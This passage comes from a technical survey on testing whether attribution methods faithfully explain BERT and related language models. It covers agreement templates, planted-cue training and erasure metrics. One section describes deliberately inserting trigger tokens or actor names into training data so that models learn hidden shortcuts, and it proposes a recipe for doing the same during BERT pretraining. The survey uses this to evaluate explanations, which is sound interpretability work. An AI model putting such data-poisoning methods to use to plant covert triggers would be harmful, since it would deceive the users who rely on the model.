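Many researchers start from templates, which are sentence patterns with slots filled from word lists. Marvin and Linzen published a widely used set in 2018, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) still takes its agreement examples from it. The examples are minimal pairs such as "The song the ministers admire" and "The songs the ministers admire", which differ only in whether the first noun is singular or plural.

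BERT also reads the words after the blank, so *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (2019) had to discard some of the existing test sentences, which earlier work had designed for left-to-right models. Words on either side can give the answer away. In "all the other albums produced by this band [MASK] their own article", the word "their" points to a plural verb, just as "albums" does. In "The author that admires the teachers [MASK] happy", the verb "admires" reveals that the author is singular. The following two patterns avoid both problems:

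- The author that the teachers watched [MASK] happy.
- The author that the teachers [MASK] watching laughed.

In both sentences, the candidates for the blank are "is" and "are". "Author" is the cue and "teachers" the distractor in the first sentence, and their roles are reversed in the second. "Watched" and "laughed" have the same form in the singular and the plural, so only the nouns indicate number. If the test uses the two patterns equally often, a method that always prefers the first noun, or the noun nearest the blank, passes only half of the items.

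Each noun should appear equally often in the singular and the plural. As with any contrastive score, both verb forms have to be single tokens. The nouns should be single tokens too, so that swapping "author" for "authors" leaves every other word in the same position.

For pronouns, reflexive forms work best because grammar determines the choice. In "The king that the woman likes hurt [MASK]", the cue is "king" and the answer is "himself". Half of the items should require "herself", because a model may favor one gender by default. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) found that a recurrent language model favored "he" unless the input gave enough evidence that the pronoun referred to a woman, and "he" was nearly four times as frequent as "she" in its training text. Such a model can get the masculine items right without using the cue.

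The score to explain is the contrastive score for the correct form against the wrong one. If it is positive, the model has chosen correctly, and the method passes if

score(cue) > score(distractor)

A method that assigns random scores passes half the time. If scores are signed, a method can also pass by giving the cue a score of zero and the distractor a negative score, so it helps to check that the cue's score is positive.

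### The original test on recurrent networks

The idea goes back to Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*. They trained four small recurrent networks to predict from the preceding words alone whether the next verb in a Wikipedia sentence would be singular or plural. A method scored a hit if its top-ranked word was the subject. They scored methods only on the correct predictions, about 1.4 million in total.

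On the LSTM, a standard recurrent network, the L2 norm of the gradient scored a hit in 63% of cases, gradient × input in 73%, Integrated Gradients with the dot product in 78% and layer-wise relevance propagation in 86%. But choosing the word before the verb gave 66%, since the subject often stands there. The gradient norm did worse than this rule, which ignores the network, and gradient × input beat it by only seven percentage points. Later tests therefore concentrated on sentences with a distractor.

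Poerner and colleagues also credited a method if the word it ranked first was any noun with the number that the network had predicted. This criterion works for wrong predictions too. If the network predicts a singular verb after a plural subject, a singular noun elsewhere in the sentence could plausibly have caused the error.

They acknowledged that the subject is not always the only clue. In "few if any events in history [are]", the word "few" also suggests a plural. They argued that such exceptions make the absolute hit rates unreliable but do not invalidate comparisons between methods. That holds if the exceptions affect all methods equally. But if a network relied on "few", a method that showed this would score lower than one that pointed to "events" regardless.

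### SmoothGrad on larger language models

Ding and Koehn (2021) extended the test to SmoothGrad and to larger networks in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*. They used a 16-layer Transformer with 247 million parameters, an LSTM, and a QRNN, which combines convolutions with a simple recurrent step. All three models process text from left to right. Ding and Koehn mention BERT only as a model others could apply the test to.

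The researchers built two test sets for verb number and two for pronoun gender, in each case one from natural text and one from templates. A natural sentence can contain several cues and distractors, so they compared the highest-scored noun that matched the verb or pronoun with the highest-scored noun that did not. They also chose harder sentences for the natural sets. For verb number, they kept 1,448 of the 49,168 sentences in the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed news text. Each had at least one distractor and something between the subject and the verb. In the gender set, which came from the CoNLL-2012 data, the nearest person mentioned always had the wrong gender.

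When a model predicted the wrong form, Ding and Koehn reversed the rule, so that a method passed if it scored a distractor highest. This matters for the Syneval templates, where the Transformer was right only 59% of the time. The reversed rule assumes that the distractor caused the error, but a model may also be wrong because it defaults to one form. In the Winobias templates, such as "The bride examined the son for injuries because", either pronoun is acceptable, and Ding and Koehn arbitrarily treated the feminine one as expected.

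A word prediction depends on more than agreement. After "At the polling station people", a model may predict "vote" partly because of "polling station", which has nothing to do with number. Ding and Koehn therefore replaced each model's output layer with a probe, a new linear layer that predicts only singular or plural, or masculine or feminine. They trained only the probe. The attribution then explains only the prediction of number or gender. For BERT, the contrastive score removes much of the unrelated influence without any training, but it still depends on the particular verb. *Beyond Patching* reduces this dependence by adding up probabilities over about 1,100 pairs of verb forms.

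Ding and Koehn used the dot product for every method. They ran SmoothGrad with 30 samples and a noise variance of 0.15 times the norm of the embedding matrix. That norm generally grows with the size of the vocabulary, so the setting cannot simply be copied to BERT. Integrated Gradients used 100 steps. The Transformer's pass rates were as follows:

| Test set | Items | Vanilla gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
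|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (number, natural) | 1,448 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Syneval (number, templates) | 6,280 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| CoNLL (gender, natural) | 586 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Winobias (gender, templates) | 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

SmoothGrad was the best of the three on every set. On the Penn Treebank, the vanilla gradient did no better than random scores.

The improvement depends on the dot product. When Ding and Koehn used the norm of the gradient instead, SmoothGrad's pass rates on the Transformer fell to between 0.44 and 0.65, about the same as the vanilla gradient's with a norm. A norm has no sign, so a strong distractor can score as high as the cue. These results do not support SmoothGrad maps that use norms, such as those from AllenNLP Interpret.

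### Consistency between inputs and between models

Ding and Koehn treated the pass rates as a measure of plausibility and added two tests of faithfulness. For input consistency, they replaced nouns in the templates without changing their number or gender. "The nun bought the son a gift because" and "The woman bought the boy a gift because" should produce similar scores at each position if the model handles both sentences the same way. For model consistency, they trained a smaller network to imitate the original and compared the two networks' scores for the same sentence. They cut the Transformer from 16 layers to 4 and removed one layer each from the LSTM and the QRNN. Both tests use Pearson correlations, which are 1 for perfectly matching patterns and around 0 for unrelated ones.

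| Model and method | Pass rate | Input consistency | Model consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, vanilla gradient | 0.55–0.78 | 0.37–0.55 | 0.10–0.29 |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 0.84–0.99 | 0.60–0.78 | 0.57–0.69 |
| Transformer, Integrated Gradients | 0.73–0.85 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.22–0.45 |
| QRNN, vanilla gradient | 0.24–0.67 | 0.22–0.57 | 0.15–0.23 |
| QRNN, SmoothGrad | 0.50–0.79 | 0.17–0.24 | 0.01–0.14 |
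| QRNN, Integrated Gradients | 0.70–0.80 | 0.39–0.62 | 0.26–0.39 |

On the Transformer, SmoothGrad had the highest correlations in both tests. On the QRNN, its scores for the original and the imitation were almost unrelated, and Integrated Gradients was clearly better. The two tests gave very different results on the LSTM, where SmoothGrad passed 98% of the Winobias items, but its scores for the original and the imitation had a correlation of only about 0.1.

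A low correlation between two networks may mean that the method is unreliable, or that the smaller network learned to give the same answers in a different way, in which case faithful scores should differ. A high correlation is also ambiguous, because a method that always gave the second word the highest score would be perfectly consistent across sentences from one template, whatever the model did. SmoothGrad's noise can also make its scores steadier, although this evidently did not help on the QRNN.

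Small changes to a model affected the results. The pass rate of Integrated Gradients on Syneval rose from 0.80 with the four-layer QRNN to 0.98 with the smaller, three-layer one. Ding and Koehn concluded that researchers should check a method on the exact model they want to explain. This check is even more important for BERT, which differs from their Transformer in training task and attention direction as well as size.

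### BERT's encoding of subject number

The test is informative about faithfulness only if BERT uses the subject's number when it fills in a verb. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, provide direct evidence that it does. They masked "is" or "are" in sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire is happy" and changed the number information inside BERT-base.

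They first trained a linear classifier to tell singular from plural subjects by BERT's vectors at the subject. The classifier's weights give a direction in the 768-dimensional space along which number varies. They removed that direction, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this until they had eight directions. They then changed a vector h to

h′ = h − α × Σ λ_j b_j

where b_j is one of the eight directions and λ_j is how far h extends along it. With α = 1, the number information disappears. With α = 2, each λ_j becomes −λ_j, so a singular subject should look plural. The main results use α = 5, which turns λ_j into −4λ_j and so pushes the vector well past its mirror image.

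BERT chose the correct form 91.7% of the time before Hao and Linzen changed the vectors at all positions in layer 8, and the wrong form 84.6% of the time afterward. The change had no measurable effect on BERT's predictions for words without grammatical number, whereas the same operation along eight random directions made those predictions far worse. Results were similar for 25 other BERT models trained from different random starting points. Because the change was large, it leaves some doubt about how BERT behaves on unaltered vectors, but an effect this specific is hard to explain if BERT does not use the directions Hao and Linzen altered.

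Test design should take into account where BERT stores information about the subject's number. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", changing only the vector at "author" in layers 0 to 6 made nearly all predictions wrong. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", where "admires" is also singular, the same change had no effect, and neither did changing the vectors at both "author" and "admires", because BERT had spread the information to other positions. There is therefore good evidence for treating the subject as the decisive word in sentences of the first kind, but much less in sentences of the second. Ding and Koehn's Syneval set includes the second kind, for example "the consultant that loves the parents", and their rule compares only the nouns.

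Related experiments support the idea that grammatical information affects BERT's predictions. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) found that removing number information harms agreement and that this information reaches the verb through intermediate tokens. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) altered BERT's encoding of relative clause boundaries and found that the number it predicted for the masked verb changed in line with English grammar.

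### Gradient attributions for BERT's masked verbs

In *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*, Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023) traced gradients through a six-layer BERT on 670 sentences with a masked verb. They started with 1,000 sentences but dropped those where BERT splits the subject or a distractor into several tokens, so the single-token rule can remove a third of a natural dataset. They used the gradients to explain the difference between the log-probabilities of the two verb forms, which equals the contrastive score.

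An ordinary gradient sums the effects of a small change along every path through the network, where each path's effect is the product of the derivatives at each step. Du and colleagues replaced the sum with a maximum, which finds the strongest path. On average, this path was stronger for the subject than for the distractors. In the last layer, 76% of the subject's gradient on this measure went through the keys, the vectors that determine how much other positions attend to a token.

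This result is relevant to methods that hold attention weights constant, such as the rule of Ali and colleagues, because these methods ignore any influence that passes through the keys. However, it is not a pass rate, because Du and colleagues reported averages over sentences, and because the strongest path can differ from the total gradient, in which other paths may cancel it.

Arras and colleagues did score individual attributions, on 28,472 Wikipedia sentences with a masked verb and at least one distractor. They explained the contrastive score, used only correct predictions, and counted a hit if the subject was among the two highest-scored tokens:

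| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.283 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.365 |
| Rule of Ali and colleagues | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.884 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.241 |

On both BERT models, AttnLRP, which passes scores through the attention weights, beat the rule that freezes those weights. This fits the finding about the keys, but on GPT-2 the freezing rule did better. Llama and GPT-2 process text from left to right, so their inputs stop before the verb and have fewer tokens, which explains their higher random score.

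The gradient norm tied for first place on BERT-base but was close to random on Llama, so a ranking of methods from left-to-right models is evidently a poor guide to BERT. Arras and colleagues could not explain why model families differed so much. They did not test SmoothGrad, so their study has no result to compare with its high pass rates on Ding and Koehn's Transformer.

Norms did badly for Ding and Koehn and well for Arras and colleagues, but the two studies used different models and scoring rules. If a norm gives "cabinet" 0.9, "keys" 0.8 and every other word less than 0.3, Arras and colleagues count a hit because the subject, "keys", is among the top two words. The same scores fail Ding and Koehn's test because the distractor, "cabinet", outranks the cue, "keys". Passing the top-two test therefore shows that a method can find the relevant nouns in a long sentence, but not that it can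 tell the cue from the distractor.

Mistakes in the labels can also distort the results. Arras and colleagues found that an earlier benchmark had marked the first subject in the sentence as correct even when it belonged to another verb. With the labels corrected, one method's average score on GPT-2 rose from about 0.60 to 0.81, where 1 means the subject always ranks first. Sentences built from templates avoid this problem because the template's author knows which noun is the subject.

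### Right answers for other reasons

The most serious objection to these tests is that the model may not have used the grammatical cue, even when its accuracy is high. *Does BERT agree?* (2019) reported that BERT was right on 94.3% of masked agreement items across 26 languages, but a model can get many such items right by relying on familiar phrases or a default answer.

Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Does BERT really agree?*, replaced the words in Marvin and Linzen's patterns to produce grammatical nonsense such as "The gift in the origins reflects". BERT-base still did well on most patterns without a distractor. With a distractor between the subject and the masked verb, its accuracy dropped close to chance, although it did well on the meaningful versions. They also replaced one word at a time in natural sentences. In several patterns with a distractor, replacing words close to the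 verb hurt performance much more than replacing the subject.

In the last experiment, the replacements kept each noun's number, so the new subject still indicated that the verb should be plural. The result shows that the particular noun mattered little, but BERT may still have relied on the noun's number. It also shows that BERT's success depends partly on the wording near the blank, so a faithful attribution might give these nearby words high scores. The cue-against-distractor rule would ignore those scores, and a top-two rule could count them as errors.

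In *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) averaged gradients of the contrastive score in a six-layer BERT, as in Integrated Gradients, with a [MASK] baseline. In sentences like "the author that the guard likes [MASK] young", the subject pushed towards the correct verb and the distractor pushed against it, as they should. But with a singular subject, "that" also pushed towards "is", as if it were a singular pronoun rather than the start of a relative clause.

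BERT's accuracy also depended on the verb in the relative clause. With a singular subject and a plural distractor, it was right in 99% of sentences with "hate" and 100% with "love", but only 82% with "like". In the attributions, "love" and "hate" acted like singular nouns, which both words can be, and so helped BERT reach the right answer for the wrong grammatical reason. Lu and colleagues based these interpretations on a few visualised sentences and called for more quantitative work, but the difference in accuracy gives the interpretations some independent support.

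The same model did worse on reflexive pronouns. When the subject was masculine and the distractor feminine, it chose the right pronoun 32% of the time. BERT-base chose correctly 96% of the time on the same template, so how much a distractor affects the answer can depend heavily on the model.

Ding and Koehn's data contain a similar case. Their smaller Transformer correctly predicted a singular verb for a sentence that begins "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery". The subject is "fact", but all three gradient methods gave "recovery" the highest score. Under their rule this counts as a pass, because "recovery" is singular too. The pass rate doesn't show whether the model relied on the nearer noun or all three methods made the same mistake.

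A pass therefore shows that an attribution is plausible, but not that it is faithful.

### Swapping the cue

Minimal pairs provide some of the missing evidence. One runs the model on all four combinations of singular and plural nouns and records how far "are" leads "is". Here are invented figures for two models:

| Nouns | Lead of "are", model A | Lead of "are", model B |
|---|---|---|
| keys, cabinet | 3 | 2 |
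| keys, cabinets | 5 | 2 |
| key, cabinet | −5 | 2 |
| key, cabinets | −2 | 2 |

Models A and B both correctly predict "are" in "The keys to the cabinet [MASK] on the table". A test that looks only at correct predictions would pass a method that ranks "keys" above "cabinet" for either model. This ranking agrees with measurements on model A, where changing "keys" to "key" lowers the lead of "are" over "is" by 8 and reverses the prediction, while changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" raises the lead by only 2. Model B always predicts "are", so the same ranking is wrong for it.

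The remedy is to keep only the items where swapping the cue reverses the prediction, and to report how many items this removes. One can also compare the attribution scores with the measured changes in the lead, so that the expected ranking comes from the model's behavior rather than from grammatical rules. If the distractor changes the lead more than the cue does, a faithful method should give the distractor the higher score. This comparison needs only three extra forward passes per item.

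With swapping, as with masking, a derivative can be correct and still disagree with the measured change, and redundant cues remain a problem. Swapping "author" for "authors" in "The author that admires the teachers [MASK] happy" makes the sentence ungrammatical, and "admires" still indicates a singular subject. BERT might keep choosing "is" even though it would have used "author" without "admires" there.

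The four versions also vary only two words, so they would not reveal whether "that" or "love" contributed too, as Lu and colleagues suspected. Checking this requires changing those words as well, for instance by replacing "that" with "whom", which can't be read as a singular pronoun, and measuring whether the lead of "is" shrinks.

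## Testing on models trained to rely on known words

To judge an attribution on natural sentences, researchers first have to find out which words the model uses. They can avoid much of this work by training the model on a rule they choose. They insert a special word into some of the training texts and make the label depend on it. If the trained model follows the rule on new texts, a faithful attribution should rank the inserted word first. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, modified datasets for this purpose and reported several deficiencies in saliency maps, attention and rationales, which are extracts that a model selects to support its answer.

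### Planting a cue and checking that the model uses it

Bastings and colleagues developed a detailed version for text classifiers. They used short film reviews (SST2, about 20 tokens each), film reviews about ten times as long (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They added made-up tokens to the vocabulary, including #0 and #1, and planted one of three rules:

- **Single token:** #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1.
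- **Token in context:** #0 and #1 have these meanings only if another special token also appears in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both #0 and #1 appear, and whichever comes first gives the label.

To make a synthetic example, they copied a text, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label by the rule alone, so a positive review could be labelled negative. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token rules, they also put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the model could not rely on that token alone.

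They then trained one model on the mixed data and another on the original data. On test texts that all contained the cue, the BERT models trained on mixed data were right at least 99.7% of the time, while those trained on the original data were right 50% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 0.6 percentage points or less on average, so the models had learned the rule as well as the original task.

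This shows that the models use the planted tokens, but not that they ignore everything else. In a glowing review labeled positive, words of praise could also contribute. Bastings and colleagues therefore also tested texts in which the rule contradicted the original label, and found very similar results.

### Results for BERT and an LSTM

They measured precision as the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, counting the top one or two tokens depending on how many the rule involves. A method that always finds just one token of a pair scores 0.5. The table gives the range over the three datasets. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input explain the logit. For the LSTM, the [MASK] row uses an unknown-word token.

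| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Gradient, mean of components | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.41–0.44 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.23–0.48 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
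| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.79–0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients, [MASK] baseline | 0.70–0.99 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.88 | 0.71–0.81 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

The gradient norm was nearly perfect on BERT but found only about half of the tokens in the LSTM's two-token rules. Gradient × input found all the single-token cues in the LSTM but did badly on BERT. Success on the simplest rule didn't guarantee success on harder ones, even for the same model. On long reviews, gradient × input dropped from 1.00 to 0.35 on the LSTM when the rule needed a second token.

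Settings mattered as much as the choice of method. For BERT on short reviews with ordered pairs, Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with a [MASK] baseline and 0.14 with a [PAD] baseline. For single tokens in the Wikipedia comments, explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered the Integrated Gradients score from 0.70 to 0.28. Increasing the number of integration steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. Each figure comes from one trained model and one run, so small differences mean little.

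Bastings and colleagues suspected that the gradient norm works well on BERT because residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input, make the gradients less noisy. That cannot explain why the mean of the same gradients did so badly, but BERT's input normalisation could. Because BERT subtracts the mean from each input vector, adding the same number to all 768 components changes nothing. The gradient's components must therefore add up to zero, so their mean is zero for every token, apart from rounding errors. These errors tend to be largest where the gradient is largest, but they can have either sign, so an important token could land at either end of the ranking. This fits the results for long reviews, where the single planted token came first 41% of the time but had an average rank of 132, about what one would expect if it otherwise came last in texts of some 220 tokens.

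Gradient × input may have failed on BERT for a related reason. As explained earlier, multiplying the gradient by BERT's full input vector gives practically zero. If the tests did this, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline should give the same ranking as gradient × input, because halving the vector doubles the gradient without changing its direction. The two methods did have identical precision in all nine BERT tests. If this is the explanation, the poor scores are little evidence of how gradient × input performs when computed on the token embedding alone.

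How well the norm works also depends on the task. These texts contain no planted distractor that pushes towards the wrong label, so a method can score well without distinguishing words that support a label from words that oppose it. Ding and Koehn's agreement sentences require that distinction, and norms did poorly on them.

### What methods highlight when there is no cue

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested whether attribution methods favor certain token positions when there is no planted cue to find. They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT on sequences of 20 punctuation marks or simple words with random labels, and the classifiers performed at chance level, as expected. Over many texts, no position should be more important than another, so they measured how far the positions of the top-ranked tokens departed from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1.

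For BERT, the departure was 0.39 to 0.53 with the plain gradient. With Integrated Gradients, it was 0.11 to 0.23 without the final multiplication by the input and 0.17 to 0.31 with it. The plain gradient also had the strongest position bias in two of the three ModernBERT tests, reaching 0.66 in one. Kamp and colleagues attribute such biases to the methods, because different methods gave different patterns for the same model. However, random labels ensure only that no position is useful for the task. A model trained on noise may still react more strongly to its first token, in which case a larger gradient for that token would be correct.

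In a second task, the classifiers learned to detect causal statements almost perfectly. The plain gradient no longer stood out in this task. On texts with causal statements, the most biased method was Integrated Gradients without multiplication by the input for BERT, and a version of SHAP for ModernBERT.

### Gendered words as the cue

Made-up tokens are unlike anything in ordinary text. In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used gendered words instead. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia articles about popular books and wrote a male, a female and a non-binary version of each. In one dataset, they changed all gendered words, so that "She touches the heart of her aunt" became "He touches the heart of his uncle". In a harder dataset, they changed only the words that refer to the subject and left "aunt" as it was. The classifier had to tell the versions apart, and only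 the changed words show which version a sentence is.

They trained different parts of BERT for this task:

| Parts of BERT trained | Accuracy, all gendered words changed | Accuracy, subject words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Classification layer only | 98.7% | 90.2% |
| Classification layer and new embeddings | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Classification layer and existing embeddings | 99.8% | 97.4% |
| Classification layer, existing embeddings and attention | 99.7% | 98.8% |

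Wilming and colleagues measure mass accuracy, the share of the total attribution that falls on the changed words. Integrated Gradients scored highest of the attribution methods on every BERT model and both datasets. Most methods scored below 0.25 on the harder dataset but often above it on the easier one. When all gendered words changed, training the embeddings but not the attention layers gave better scores than training only the classification layer or fine-tuning all three parts. They conclude that BERT's original embeddings contain gender bias that affects the attributions.

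Integrated Gradients thus did best on BERT in this benchmark but poorly in the one by Bastings and colleagues. The scoring may account for part of the difference. If a method gives the decisive word 0.2 and each of nine other words 0.1, its precision is 1 because it ranks the right word first, but its mass accuracy is only 0.2/1.1 ≈ 0.18. Because norms are never negative and rarely zero, they can rank words well and still give most of the total to irrelevant ones.

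More fundamentally, GECOBench does not measure faithfulness. If BERT uses "kitchen" as evidence that a sentence is about a woman, a faithful attribution should highlight "kitchen", but doing so lowers its mass accuracy. Wilming and colleagues state that they want to test whether attributions pick out words statistically related to the label, and they consider the usual talk of features "used" by a model misleading. A simple covariance between words and labels scored highest in their benchmark, but it does not involve the model, so it can't reveal what a particular BERT relies on.

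### Formal languages

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, used artificial languages whose rules they knew completely. They trained small networks to distinguish valid strings from strings with one altered symbol, until the networks made no errors on either training or test data. In one language, a valid string starts with two identical symbols, so "aabcb" is valid and "cabcb" is not. They argue that a network can classify every string correctly only if it has learned the rule.

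The first "a" in "aabcb" matters only because it matches the second. A single score per symbol cannot express this, so Jumelet and Zuidema tested methods that score pairs. Integrated Hessians, for example, applies Integrated Gradients to its own output to measure how one symbol changes the contribution of another. They scored each method by how highly it ranked the correct pairs, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On an LSTM, Integrated Hessians scored 0.81 with a zero baseline, 1.00 with baselines drawn from valid strings and 0.31 with baselines drawn from altered strings. They report similar results for Transformers.

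Their closest result to a masked language model concerns RoBERTa, which they had fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are acceptable English. They checked whether the methods gave high scores to pairs of words that depend on each other grammatically. The best baselines for artificial languages were not the best for RoBERTa. The following scores are for a method that removes both members of a pair:

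| What replaces the removed pair | Nested brackets, LSTM | English sentences, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vectors | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Symbols or words sampled from a corpus | 0.94 | 0.49 |

This could mean that the ranking of methods does not carry over, or that RoBERTa uses grammatical dependencies less than the test assumes. Results from small artificial tasks are difficult to carry over to large language models, which Jumelet and Zuidema call the attribution generalisation problem and consider unsolved. RoBERTa did not predict any masked words in this experiment.

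### Natural cues are weaker

The planted tokens in these tests always decide the label, while natural cues usually just make one answer more likely. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used a subtler cue. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews after inserting certain actors' names into positive or negative reviews, affecting only 0.3% of the training set. When they later put the actor associated with negative reviews into positive ones, accuracy fell from 84% to 54%, so the model relied on the name in many reviews but not all. With the names in 1% of the training reviews, it relied on them almost completely.

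Eshuijs and colleagues then compared the attribution for the planted name with that for a random name in the same review. This is a stricter test than checking whether the planted name ranks high, because a method might favour all names. Integrated Gradients separated the two names less well than LIME did.

Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, directly compared a planted cue with a natural one in BERT. They computed gradient norms for many reviews and grouped reviews with similar highlighted words. With a planted two-token rule, one group contained all 227 synthetic reviews and no others. They then looked for real reviews that reveal their verdict with a rating such as "3/10". One group consisted almost entirely of such reviews, but it contained only half of the 245 in the sample. In most of the other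 half, at most one digit was among the five highest-scored tokens. Because this cue was not planted, the attribution alone cannot show whether the gradient norm missed the rating in those reviews or BERT relied on the rest of the text.

### Planting a cue in masked word prediction

None of these studies planted a cue for masked word prediction, and none tested SmoothGrad. But the design needs few changes, because further pretraining can teach BERT a planted rule much as fine-tuning teaches it to a classifier. One could proceed as follows:

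1. Choose two single-token words that fit the same sentences, such as "Monday" and "Tuesday", and collect texts that contain one of them.
2. Add the new tokens #0, #1 and #2 to the vocabulary. Insert #0 into 90% of the "Monday" texts and 10% of the "Tuesday" texts, and insert #1 into the others. Insert #2 into a random half of all texts, so that it carries no information.
3. Continue pretraining on these texts and on ordinary ones. Mask the day in the planted texts, and mask other tokens, including the new ones, at the usual rate.
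4. Train a second model in the same way, but assign #0 and #1 at random.
5. On new texts, swap #0 and #1 and measure the change in the contrastive score, "Monday" minus "Tuesday". It should be large for the first model and close to zero for the second.
6. Compute attributions for the contrastive score in the first model, and check whether #0 or #1 ranks first and #2 ranks low.

With the 90% rate, we know how large the cue's effect should be, as well as its rank. A text with #0 is nine times as likely to come from the "Monday" set as from the "Tuesday" set, other things being equal, so #0 should raise a perfectly trained model's contrastive score by ln 9 ≈ 2.2. Swapping #0 for #1 should then lower the score by 4.4. At 60%, the swap should lower it by only 0.8, which lets us test whether a method still finds a weak cue. At 100%, no finite score would be high enough, so training would keep raising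 it, making saturation more likely.

The uninformative token #2 is a control for methods that highlight anything unusual. New tokens may start with shorter embeddings than ordinary words, and because BERT rescales its input, a shorter input vector has a larger gradient. The gradient norm could therefore rank a new token highly for reasons unrelated to the rule. Bastings and colleagues do not report such a control, so it is unclear whether short embeddings contributed to the norm's high scores.

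Such a test would still use a modified BERT and an artificial cue. A more natural alternative is to generate the whole training text from a known grammar. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) did this in *Transparency at the Source*. They derived about 2.5 million weighted rules from English books, generated 7.5 million sentences, and trained small versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa to predict masked words in them. They also found an efficient way to compute the exact probability of every word at a masked position under the grammar. The models came fairly close to these probabilities, with a pseudo-perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts the hidden words) of 71 to 72, compared with 63.9 for the grammar.

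Jumelet and Zuidema suggested using this set-up to evaluate attribution methods but did not do so. One could calculate from the grammar how much changing a context word should affect the prediction, then compare the result with the word's attribution. Because the models do not match the grammar exactly, one would also have to change the word in the model's input and confirm that the prediction shifts as calculated.

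## Masking the highlighted words and measuring the effect

Planting a cue requires training a new model, and testing on a grammatical cue requires sentences that contain one. An erasure test works on any sentence and on the original model. One hides the words that an attribution highlights and checks whether the prediction suffers. For a masked word, the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the attribution and rank the context words by it.
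2. Replace the top share, for example the highest-ranked fifth, with [MASK]. Leave [CLS], [SEP] and the original blank as they are.
3. Run the model again and record how much the score falls.
4. Mask the same number of randomly chosen context words, record the fall, and average over many draws.
5. Repeat this for larger shares.

The attribution passes if masking its top words lowers the score more than masking random words does. A large drop alone is weak evidence, because masking almost any two words of a short sentence lowers the score somewhat.

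### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, defined the two measures that most later studies use. They worked with the probability of the predicted class, but the formulas suit any score f. If x is the full input and r the set of highlighted words, then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

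High comprehensiveness means that the model's prediction depended on the highlighted words. Low sufficiency means that those words alone were nearly enough to produce it. Because lower sufficiency scores are better, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) reversed that measure in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, so readers have to check which version a paper reports.

Take the sentence "The woman said [MASK] was tired", which has five context words. Suppose that "she" leads "he" by 4 logits in the full sentence and trails by 1 when all five words are masked. The other figures are also invented:

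| Word | Lead of "she" with this word masked | Comprehensiveness | Lead with only this word visible | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 4.0 | 0.0 | −0.8 | 4.8 |
| woman | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| said | 3.8 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| was | 3.9 | 0.1 | −1.0 | 5.0 |
| tired | 3.6 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 4.3 |
| Average (random choice) | 3.26 | 0.74 | −0.02 | 4.02 |

An attribution that ranks "woman" first scores 3.0 on comprehensiveness and 1.5 on sufficiency, far better than a random choice on both. One that ranks "tired" first scores 0.4 and 4.3, worse than random on both.

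If "she" and "he" are the only candidates, masking "woman" lowers the probability of "she" from 0.98 to 0.73, so the comprehensiveness of "woman" measured in probabilities is only 0.25.

The two measures can also give conflicting results. If a sentence contains two redundant cues and the attribution highlights only one, comprehensiveness will be poor but sufficiency will be good. DeYoung and colleagues did not claim to have found the best measures, and they called how to measure faithfulness an open question.

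### Inputs unlike the training data

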